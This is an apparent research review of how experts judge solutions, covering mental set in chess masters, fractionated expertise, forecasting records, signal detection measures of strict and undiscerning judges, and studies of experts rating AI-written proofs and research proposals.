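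The Einstellung effect can occur even when Kahneman and Klein's conditions are met. Chess has regular cues and clear feedback, yet chess masters still miss the shorter checkmate. Klein's research on fire commanders suggests why. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and adopted it if they foresaw no serious problem. This is fast and usually works, but a commander whose plan puts out the fire does not learn whether another plan would have put it out sooner.

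### Expert in part of a job

In the early 1990s, psychologists held two conflicting views of experts. Those who studied decisions found many biases in experts' judgement, while those who studied thinking and memory found that experts did better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while researchers of thinking and memory had mostly looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

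Kahneman and Klein summarize James Shanteau's survey of occupations, which found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

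Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices and poor at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Being good at a task may not even make someone good at judging others who do it. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that expertise can make competition judges less accurate.

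This makes overconfidence more likely, since an auditor who is nearly always right about invoices has some reason to feel like a good auditor. According to Kahneman and Klein, feeling sure of an intuition doesn't protect against error, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians and other judges with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 William Grove and others reviewed 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, and found a smaller advantage. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and 65 showed no difference.

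Another study points to inconsistency, which is nearly the opposite of the rigidity these results may seem to show. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He used each clinician's answers to estimate the weight the clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales, then applied these weights to new patients by formula. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own weights, so its advantage must have come from applying them the same way every time, which the clinicians failed to do.

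A formula is completely rigid, and its consistency evidently improves predictions when cues are weak and new cases resemble old ones. Consistency does not help when the outcome depends on something the formula leaves out. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend formulas only where there is a body of similar cases and conditions are unlikely to change.

### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, and experts rated how likely each was. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, barely did better than someone who gave each outcome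 the same probability. But they did much better than undergraduates.

Tetlock's experts struggled to predict better than specialists from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates, but both are harder to beat than random guessing. Tetlock therefore rejects the claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Many people know only the first half of this result, often in that form.

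In the book, Tetlock also divided experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, and "foxes", who know many things. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the foxes had modest but real foresight, while the hedgehogs overrated their own. This finding bears more directly on rigidity, because we would expect it if a favourite theory kept hedgehogs from considering other outcomes. But hedgehogs and foxes are different people, who may also differ in knowledge or caution. Researchers used matched chess positions to test the effect of the smothered mate, but nobody tested whether hedgehogs would have forecast better without their theory.

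Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's work that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex, but Tetlock's main questions covered only one to five years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with.

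So even within political forecasting, experts can be skilled at some tasks and not others. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was a small side project, and they classed people as experts by postgraduate training and professional identity, without testing their skill. The results also depend on how history turned out. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war instead.

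### Told they were wrong

Feedback helps only people who respond to it sensibly. Kang and Kim (2022), in *The Fragility of Experts*, argue that experts can respond badly because criticism threatens their sense of being experts. In their experiments, baseball fans and people who did not follow the sport predicted the outcomes of pitches they saw on video, while investors and students estimated how much money new companies would attract. Everyone then heard that they had done badly and made further predictions. The researchers looked for over-precise judgements, which express more certainty than the person's knowledge justifies. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* gives the rates of these judgements.

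| Group | Over-precise before criticism | Over-precise after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| Novices | 22.4% | 13.2% |

CUHK Business School's *When Experts Become Liabilities* reports that criticism had this effect on experts when it came from other experts or from actual results, but not from novices. Experts became less over-precise if they first wrote about their values or strengths, which supports the idea that they felt threatened.

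The experiments are weaker evidence about learning. Everyone received the same negative feedback, however well they had predicted, so it contained no information about their accuracy. An expert who had predicted well had good reason to doubt it. Kang also accepts that some people may have been frustrated or stopped trying. In addition, being a baseball fan is a modest form of expertise.

Kang and Kim found a similar pattern in a long-running survey that asks American chief financial officers to predict stock market returns. When returns had fallen short of an officer's forecast, the chance of an over-precise new forecast rose by 26%.

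*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey but suggests the opposite. It examined 14,800 forecasts in which officers gave a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it 31.5% of the time. The average range was 14.3 percentage points wide, while past returns would have justified about 40. But officers whose range had missed gave one that was, on average, two points wider a year later. The two studies define failure differently, which may explain part of the conflict. A return can fall short of a forecast and still lie within the range, or it can miss the range by being too high. Boutros and colleagues' result makes it hard to claim that experts generally become more certain after a mistake.

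The officers studied by Boutros and colleagues learned too little from their misses. They widened their ranges by three points after a first miss, but by the ninth they had stopped widening them. Those whose ranges were worst at the start adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues show that a person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability would also change less with experience, because each new result adds less to what the person already knows. Firmer beliefs are therefore not irrational in themselves, but these officers had become firm about ranges that were still far too narrow. *Managerial Recalibrations*, a related paper by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, reports that officers narrowed their ranges after a success, so a lucky forecast made them more overconfident.

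### Why a good record says little about rare cases

An expert's overall accuracy mostly reflects the cases that come up most often. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of conventional solutions and 60% of unconventional ones, and that 2% of the solutions in a test are unconventional. The judge's overall score is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%

A judge equally good at assessing conventional and unconventional solutions would score 95%. In a test of 1,000 solutions, chance would typically move a score by about 0.7 points, which is the difference between these two judges. Even a judge who got every unconventional solution wrong would score 93.1%.

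High accuracy can be misleading in forecasts of rare events. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that changed in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have been right more than 75% of the time but would have missed every change.

A separate test with 100 unconventional solutions would easily distinguish 60% accuracy from 95%. Without such a test, nobody can infer a judge's accuracy on unconventional solutions from a good overall record, and the judge has little chance to improve it. A professional who assesses 500 solutions a year would see only ten unconventional ones. The weakness would begin to matter if unconventional solutions became common, for instance because computer programs proposed them. If they made up 30% of all solutions, the judge's overall accuracy would fall to 84.5%.

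### Poor discernment or a strict standard

Two judges can both accept only 60% of correct unconventional solutions for different reasons. One may be unable to tell good solutions from bad, while the other may tell them apart well but need strong evidence before accepting an unusual one. A test containing only correct unconventional solutions would give both judges the same score. If the test also includes wrong solutions, researchers can distinguish the two judges using a method from signal detection theory.

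The theory assumes that each solution gives the judge an impression of quality, that correct solutions look better on average, and that the judge accepts whatever exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity measures how far apart correct and wrong solutions are in the judge's impressions. The criterion measures where the judge puts the cut-off. With H for the hit rate (the share of correct solutions the judge accepts) and F for the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong ones),

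sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive criterion means the judge leans towards rejection.

| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
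| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Undiscerning | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The strict judge tells good solutions from bad ones nearly as well as the neutral judge does, and mainly needs to relax the cut-off. Relaxing it would not help the undiscerning judge much, because that judge would accept more wrong solutions along with the correct ones. The undiscerning judge has to learn what makes an unconventional solution good.

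Strictness can also be sensible. If only 50 of 1,000 unconventional solutions were correct, the neutral judge would reject five correct ones and accept 95 wrong ones, making 100 mistakes. The strict judge would reject 20 correct ones and accept 19 wrong ones, making 39 mistakes. If half of the 1,000 were correct, the neutral judge would still make 100 mistakes, but the strict judge would make 210. Whether strictness is a fault therefore depends on how many unconventional solutions are correct and how serious each kind of mistake is.

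Small tests can give misleading sensitivity values. If the strict judge's 2% comes from accepting one wrong solution out of 50, accepting one more would lower the sensitivity from 2.31 to 2.00.

### Ideas that nobody tests

A judge in ordinary work could not calculate either measure, because both require knowing which of the rejected solutions were correct. When 50 of the 1,000 unconventional solutions are correct, the strict judge accepts 49, and trying them out reveals 30 successes and 19 failures. The other 951, which include 20 correct solutions, go untested. If they included 200 correct solutions, the judge's hit rate would be 13% instead of 60%, but the judge would still see only the same 30 successes and 19 failures.

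Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A manager who rejects everyone with a low test score never sees how they would have performed, so experience cannot correct a mistaken belief in the test. If the people hired also get the best mentors, their success will seem to confirm that the manager chose well.

The missing feedback may also make judges stricter over time. They see which accepted ideas fail but not which rejected ideas would have succeeded, so every mistake they notice is a reason to raise the cut-off. Hogarth and colleagues discuss a related pattern, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and so never find out that it is usually good. For example, a manager may abandon a new process because its immediate effects were bad.

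Wellock (2026), in *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, points out that in many Olympic sports a single national body controls coaching, funding and entry to competitions, so an athlete it wrongly leaves out loses the means of proving the selectors wrong. Wellock could not score selectors' private decisions, but compared public forecasts with a simple rule that assumes performance will continue as before. In biathlon the rule was more accurate than the forecasts, including those by coaches and other leaders of the sport, though there were few of these. Results in other sports were mixed.

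An organisation can recover some of the missing feedback by testing a random sample of what its experts reject. A sample of 100 from the 951 rejected solutions would contain, on average, about two correct ones if 20 of the 951 were correct, and about 21 if 200 were. This is easy for factory schedules that a computer can simulate, but much harder for people. Wellock proposes that sports bodies record the forecast behind each discretionary selection and check it later. This would show how the chosen athletes turned out, but not what the others would have achieved with the same coaching.

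## Judging a solution that someone else has found

An expert who assesses a colleague's solution does not have to come up with it. If a familiar solution does harm only by keeping better ones from coming to mind, showing the expert a better one should remove the harm. But if the familiar solution also affects how the expert weighs the alternatives, a capable expert may still reject the better one.

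### Checking and estimating

A person can check some solutions by calculation, including the three-move checkmate that the candidate masters missed. Black has few useful replies, and a player who works through them knows that the win is sound, even if it looked odd at first.

Most chess plans do not end in checkmate, so players have to stop calculating at some position and estimate who stands better. People judging a product design or a research proposal also have to estimate, because its worth depends on things that have not happened yet. This leaves more room for a familiar idea to influence their judgment. In *From Spark to Spotlight*, a dissertation on how creative ideas succeed, Horton argues that the conditions in which people judge an idea matter most when its value is hard to verify directly.

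### A plan that specialists named and rejected

In the third chess experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, experts misjudged an idea in their own field. The 12 opening specialists had ten minutes for each of three positions. Most of them mentioned the right plan for the last position, yet only four grandmasters chose it.

The plan is to advance a pawn that White can capture. In return, Black's knights get good squares, and Black can usually win the pawn back.

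| Position | White's bishop | White's knight | The pawn advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | On its first square | In the centre | Good |
| Second | On a new square | In the centre | Bad, because the bishop and knight help White to keep the extra pawn |
| Third | Still on the new square | Off to one side | Good again, because the knight cannot get back in time |

All 12 players solved the first two positions. Those who mentioned the plan in the third position and then rejected it had found it but misjudged it, so a colleague who suggested it would have told them nothing new.

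The positions suggest how this could happen. In both the second and third, Black may have to retreat a knight to a passive square. The retreat leaves White with the advantage in the second position, but in the third the knight soon moves on to a much better square. A player who stopped calculating at the retreat would have seen the same discouraging result in both. Judging a plan involves some searching, so a mental set could interfere with that search even after the player has thought of the plan.

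The players who found the plan had a median rating of 2547, against 2258 for those who did not, a significant difference even in this small group. But nobody saw the third position without the second, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from the earlier rejection and how much from the difficulty of the position. The players were also judging their own idea, and they might have examined a colleague's suggestion more carefully or dismissed it sooner.

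### New products

Experts can be better than novices at appreciating a new product. *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (Moreau, Lehmann and Markman, 2001) reports two experiments on how people's existing knowledge affects their response to innovations. With continuous innovations, which build on existing products, experts reported understanding the product better than novices did, saw more net benefits in it and liked it more.

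This advantage may not extend to products that break with existing ones. In the companion paper *What Is It?*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) point out that really new products require consumers to build new knowledge structures instead of adjusting old ones. One way to do this is to borrow from familiar categories. Someone seeing a digital camera for the first time, for example, could think of it as a film camera or as a kind of scanner, and would notice different benefits in each case. An expert on film cameras has an obvious category, but it may not be the most helpful one.

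Experts may also pay too little attention to what is new. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which consumers who knew more beforehand learned less about a new product. They were able to learn more than other people but lacked the motivation, and the problem arose when they first met the information, not when they tried to remember it. In two of the studies, the researchers manipulated prior knowledge, so the result does not depend only on differences between people who become knowledgeable and those who don't.

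An expert can therefore reject a proposal without taking in the part that makes it better. This differs from the failure in the chess experiment, where the specialists had a strong reason to examine the position and still misjudged the plan.

### Original ideas

To find out whether people undervalue original ideas, researchers need an independent measure of how original or good the ideas are. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, wrote the ideas themselves. They asked 181 undergraduates to act as managers at an advertising agency and read emails in which six teams developed campaigns for a health club or a holiday package. Two campaigns were meant to be highly original, two average and two unoriginal. Three psychologists had given the ideas mean ratings of 4.7, 3.3 and 1.2 on a five-point scale. The researchers measured how far the students' ratings were from targets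 of 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5.

The average error was 1.23 points for the highly original campaigns, 0.83 for those of average originality and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. Originality accounted for about 25% of the variation in errors, and students tended to rate the highly original campaigns too low.

Some of this would happen with any uncertain judge, because people who are unsure often choose a rating near the middle of the scale, which produces errors at both ends. The fairest comparison is between the highly original and unoriginal campaigns, because both targets were 1.5 points from the middle. The rating errors for these two differed by only about a third of a point.

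The students could also tell the campaigns apart. The size of their errors implies that their average rating was at least 3.27 for the highly original campaigns (4.5 − 1.23) and at most 2.41 for the unoriginal ones (1.5 + 0.91). The emails may have helped them, since the researchers wrote these so that the teams with more original ideas also worked together in more creative ways.

It is also doubtful that the "highly original" ideas were highly original. In the example that Licuanan and colleagues print, the team proposes a discount for members who bring a friend, along with points towards gift certificates. One team member mentions that a similar offer worked at another club. A student who gave this campaign a three may have judged its originality more accurately than the scoring assumed.

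In *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, Blair and Mumford (2007) asked 165 undergraduates to choose between 72 pairs of projects that a charitable foundation might fund. The students picked original ideas 40% of the time they appeared, risky ideas 41%, and ideas that fitted social norms 57%. They did this even though the foundation's stated goal was to expand in new and useful directions and every idea had been rated above average for usefulness.

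The study's very large effect size (0.87) reflects how much the choices depended on all 12 attributes in the study, not on originality alone. Students were even less likely to choose ideas with a complete description (33%), so avoiding risk was not their only concern. More importantly, nobody knew which projects would have succeeded, so the results show that students preferred conventional ideas but not that this preference was mistaken.

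### Forecasting the success of circus acts

Justin Berg, who studies organisations at Stanford, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) compares their predictions with the responses of 13,248 audience members. According to Lee (2016), Berg's team collected more than 150 videos of acts from around the world, and each professional watched ten and predicted how much audiences would like them, share them and support them financially.

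Some of the professionals were creators, who develop new acts, and others were managers, who choose the acts for a show. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but overestimated their own. Managers tended to undervalue novel acts and favour conventional ones. Some novel acts did badly with audiences, but others were among the most successful.

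The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes Berg's conclusion that as people learn more about their field, their ability to forecast the success of new ideas will probably decline or at best stay the same. The comparison between creators and managers does not establish this because, as Lee reports, most of the managers had been creators themselves, so they did not necessarily know more or less about circus acts. Managers who still did creative work were more accurate than those who only managed, which suggests that a person's current job matters. But Berg did not assign people to these jobs, and those who give up creative work may have had different tastes all along.

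Berg dealt with this problem in a laboratory experiment by assigning roles at random. Some participants thought up new products, while others described criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already tested. Those who had thought up products were more likely to put the best idea first. Since the two groups differed only in what they had just been doing, their frame of mind must have affected their judgement. Similarly, in ErEl and Meiran's experiments, people who had just followed a given rule were slower to find a new one.

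However, the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so participants who had merely come to prefer novel ideas would have ranked it first without being better judges. The field study is more convincing on this point because it included novel acts that failed.

People can undervalue good ideas even when the ideas are their own. In five experiments, Berg (2019) asked participants to rank their rough ideas before developing them, and they tended to rank the one with the most potential too low. Because the ideas were their own, resistance to other people's suggestions cannot explain this error. Uncertainty may contribute to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, a 2011 study by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues found that people say they value creativity but have a hidden bias against creative ideas when a decision is uncertain. The bias made them worse at recognising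 a creative idea.

### Evidence that contradicts a belief

Scientists' own views can influence how they judge other people's work. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler reported studies of 297 advanced science students and 195 practising scientists. Both groups rated research as more accurate and credible if its results supported what they already believed. The effect was larger for general verdicts on a study than for specific, analytical judgements, which suggests that people are less biased when they have something definite to check.

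Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, found a similar effect among 94 participants who stated a belief before reading a research report. When the results agreed with their belief, participants rated the study's methods higher and considered the findings more important, interesting and obvious.

This is not always a mistake. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure of a theory and half of all studies are sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A sound study will then support the theory with a probability of

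0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

and a flawed one with a probability of 50%. If a study supports the theory, the chance that it is sound is 82 ÷ (82 + 50), or 62%. If it contradicts the theory, the chance is 18 ÷ (18 + 50), or 26%. The scientist is right to be more suspicious of the second study.

This defence is weaker when scientists can examine the methods directly, because they have less need to guess a study's quality from its result. It also depends on whether they have good reason to be 90% sure. If a whole profession is confident in a mistaken theory, its members will be most suspicious of the studies that could correct them.

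Researchers found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each considered the arguments for their own side more convincing. They proposed a possible mechanism, discussed by Edwards (1996), in which people accept welcome arguments at face value and examine unwelcome ones closely. The chess specialists seem to have made nearly the opposite mistake, since they did not examine the unwelcome plan closely enough to discover that it worked. Telling a judge to look harder at an unfamiliar proposal could therefore help in the chess case but make matters worse in the death penalty case.

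### The feeling of insight

Someone who can't check a solution may judge it by whether it feels right. A sudden feeling of understanding, the "Aha!" moment, is especially persuasive. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested how well this feeling predicts whether an answer is correct. They gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins. After each answer, students rated from 1 to 5 how much it had felt like an "Aha!" moment. Nobody told them whether they were right.

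| Puzzle | Correct answers | Average rating when right | Average rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matchstick sum | 33% | 3.24 | 2.76 |
| Second matchstick sum | 48% | 2.52 | 2.11 |
| Triangle of coins | 34% | 3.60 | 2.25 |
| Matchstick fish | 17% | 3.33 | 1.98 |

Students rated correct answers higher than wrong ones on every puzzle, so the feeling carries some information. But correctness accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings. On average, students rated their wrong answers to the first matchstick sum higher than their right answers to the second.

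Students gave the highest ratings for the feeling of insight when their first move was already right. Psychologists have often assumed that the feeling comes from abandoning a wrong approach and seeing the problem in a new way, in which case the highest ratings should have come from students who began with a wrong move and then found the answer. Wiley and Miller suggest that students were responding to the ease of reaching an answer or the pleasure of having found one. They acknowledge that some students may have changed their view of the problem before reporting a first move.

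If the "Aha!" feeling depends on how easy thinking feels, it would be a poor guide for someone with a mental set, because familiar solutions also come to mind easily. It may be no better for judging other people's solutions. Wiley and Miller cite studies in which people had "Aha!" experiences after a researcher showed them the answer, and others in which people reported more insights when irrelevant changes made thinking feel easier. A clear presentation might therefore make a wrong solution feel like an insight.

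### When people do recognise a good solution

Evidence also suggests that people usually recognise a better solution once they see it, especially if they can check it. The chess experts who overestimated how many of their colleagues would find the short win had seen it themselves and evidently had no trouble understanding why it worked. The Independent's report of strong players who deny that a faster win exists does not contradict this, because those players had heard that there was one but had not seen the moves.

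In Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's experiment, most of the students who watched a video of the shortcut went on to use it. Residents in van den Berge and colleagues' study accepted many of the wrong diagnoses the researchers suggested, but they accepted more of the right ones.

Even original ideas, whose worth is harder to check, may be easier to recognise than the experiments with undergraduates suggest. ARF, an advertising research organisation, describes a study by Kilgour, Koslow and O'Connor that used a brief for a household brand. The study found that originality is fairly easy to recognise and accept. People disagreed more about whether an idea was appropriate, and an idea's creators rated it as more appropriate than outside judges did. An outside judge who rejects an original idea may therefore have noticed its originality but doubted that it suited the task. The judge could be mistaken,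 or could be correcting for the creator's optimism.

These results come from different people doing different tasks, so they cannot show how much of the Einstellung effect remains when a person no longer has to find the solution. A better experiment would have the same chess players both find and judge moves. Researchers would need many positions, each in two versions, one with a familiar solution and one without. In some positions, players would look for the best move. In others, they would judge whether a move another player had proposed was the best one. Half of the proposals would be wrong, and no player would see both versions of a position.

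Some of the wrong proposals would have to be unfamiliar moves. Otherwise, players could do well by accepting anything unusual. Some positions should contain a forced checkmate, and others a plan that has been analyzed long enough to establish its value. Researchers would measure how much the familiar solution reduces success at finding moves, and how much it changes players' sensitivity and criterion when they judge proposals. Comparing success rates on the two tasks would be misleading, because a player who guesses will be right about half the time when judging a proposal but almost never when looking for a move.

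If a familiar solution only blocks the search for a better one, players should judge proposals equally well in both versions, even in the kinds of position where they often fail to find the move themselves. If the third chess experiment revealed a more general weakness, the familiar solution should lower their sensitivity to good plans but have little effect on their judgement of checkmates. If the familiar solution makes players more cautious about alternatives, only their criterion for accepting a proposal should change.

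The experiment would need a fair number of players. With 20 correct proposals in each version, a player with a true hit rate of 80% would typically score about nine percentage points above or below that by chance. Averaging over 40 players would reduce this error to about 1.4 points, but recruiting 40 grandmasters to test whether the strongest players are also better at judging solutions would be hard.

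## Experts judging solutions produced by machines

Chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and some of their best moves look like mistakes to strong players. AI systems now write mathematical proofs and research proposals for experts to assess. Some chess specialists mentioned the right plan and then rejected it, which suggests that a familiar idea can distort how an expert judges an alternative. If so, experts may reject good machine solutions for departing from normal practice.

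If mental set impairs experts' judgment of unconventional machine solutions, experts should judge these solutions less accurately than conventional ones. Lower accuracy alone would not show that mental set is the cause, because an unusual solution often takes more work to check.

### How to test the claim

Researchers would need four kinds of machine solution.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
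| Conventional | Most experts should accept it | A rigid expert may accept it because it looks familiar |
| Unconventional | A rigid expert may reject it | A rigid expert will probably reject it, without having found the error |

With all four kinds, researchers could measure experts' sensitivity and criterion separately for conventional and unconventional solutions.

Researchers studying how experts judge unconventional machine solutions would have to establish which solutions are correct without relying on the judges or their colleagues, for instance by trying the solutions out or having a computer check a proof line by line. They would also have to define "unconventional" in advance, perhaps by counting how often people in the field have used the same approach. If they asked the judges, a solution might be labeled unconventional only because the judges disliked it. Finally, they would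 have to hide the source of each solution and mix in solutions by people, so that distrust of machines could not affect the result.

If experts judged unconventional solutions less accurately, the cause would still be unclear. Researchers could test for mental set with matched pairs of problems, as in the chess experiments. Experts would judge the same unconventional solution in two versions of a problem, one in which the usual approach also seems to work and one in which it plainly fails. They would have to judge whether the solution works, not whether they prefer it, since an expert may reasonably prefer the usual approach when both work. If experts wrongly rejected the solution more often when the usual approach seemed to work, mental set would be a good explanation.

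We know of no study with this design. Some studies include parts of it.

### Referees of machine-written proofs

In mathematics, an unusual proof is worth as much as a conventional one if it is valid. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems produced 39 solutions, and at least two specialists refereed each one. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them, but none was written by a human. Referees gave the most weight to correctness and assessed novelty separately.

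Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that passed. The most relevant is about a heat equation with random noise, and had taken its contributors four to five weeks. One system solved it correctly by a new method, which impressed the referees. So experts can recognise a correct, unconventional machine solution, at least when they are specialists with time to check it.

Some mathematicians also seem to welcome unusual solutions. Before the test, Richard Schwartz, who contributed a geometry problem, wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, but all of them adapted a proof he had already published. Someone who likes unusual ideas in general may still misjudge a particular one.

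The study cannot show how often referees made mistakes, because their verdicts determined which proofs counted as correct. If they had wrongly rejected an unusual proof, it would have counted as a failure by the machine. The way AI solutions are written may make such mistakes more likely. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A referee who has seen this several times has good reason to suspect a gap wherever a step is unfamiliar.

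The same project released a third batch of results in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that wrong solutions could now receive negative scores, while a blank page scored zero, to reflect the burden of reading a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and zero. That makes 23 correct solutions out of a possible 50. When nearly half of the proofs could be right, a referee who turns down anything doubtful will reject many correct ones.

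The instructions to graders matter too. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts graded university-level proofs and were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. This instruction is sensible, but it means the scores cannot show what graders would do without it. The reference solution could also influence graders by making one approach familiar. Researchers could easily test this by giving the reference to only half of the graders and comparing how the two groups score valid proofs that depart from it.

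### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts who assess a research idea usually have to guess whether it will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested these guesses by having the ideas carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 language processing researchers an idea from either a human expert or a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, in both cases without knowing the source of the ideas.

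| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points, significantly more on all four measures than the human ideas' scores, which fell by at most 0.6. After the work was done, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences were not significant.

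The reviewers considered the AI ideas more novel than the human ones and rated them too highly, which is nearly the opposite of what the claim predicts. Their early scores were also a poor guide to the later ones, and the AI ideas that had excited them most tended to be less exciting once the results were in. The model is now old, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of current AI ideas, but the reviewers' error is still informative.

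De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Innovating with Generative AI*. AI systems write fluent, well-organised text, and evaluators may mistake this polish for quality. Polish could offset people's bias against novel ideas when they are uncertain, so evaluators might score an unusual idea in polished prose too high or too low.

In a more recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts rated AI ideas below human ones. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told the source. Half were AI research proposals and half were papers that researchers had published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. In the earlier study, experts came up with the human ideas specifically for the comparison, whereas the human ideas in *IdeaTaste* came from finished papers,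 so researchers had already thought them worth publishing. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Zhong and colleagues also separated AI proposals that shared an idea with a human paper from those that did not. Reviewers gave the first group 54 for expected success and the second 47. The researchers conclude that the proposals without a human counterpart were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. But nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the lower scores could also mean that reviewers underrated unfamiliar ideas. Human papers without an AI counterpart scored slightly higher than those with one (72 against 69). This does not show that the reviewers were fair to unconventional work, because a paper can be conventional among researchers even if no AI proposed the same idea.

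In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 comparisons, which included only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

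These figures put a rough limit on the researchers' accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Then two judges agree with a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

If judges' errors are independent, agreement of 53% implies that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. If the judges share a mental set, they will agree on some wrong answers, and their true accuracy will be lower.

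Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements between researchers over proposals. They attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, and 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. An expert who rejects a good proposal may therefore simply have misread it.

In the final set of comparisons, the researchers tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 for five models) and less feasible. This suggests that they had no general dislike of unusual ideas, but it doesn't show that they judged such ideas well, because there were no results to compare their preferences with.

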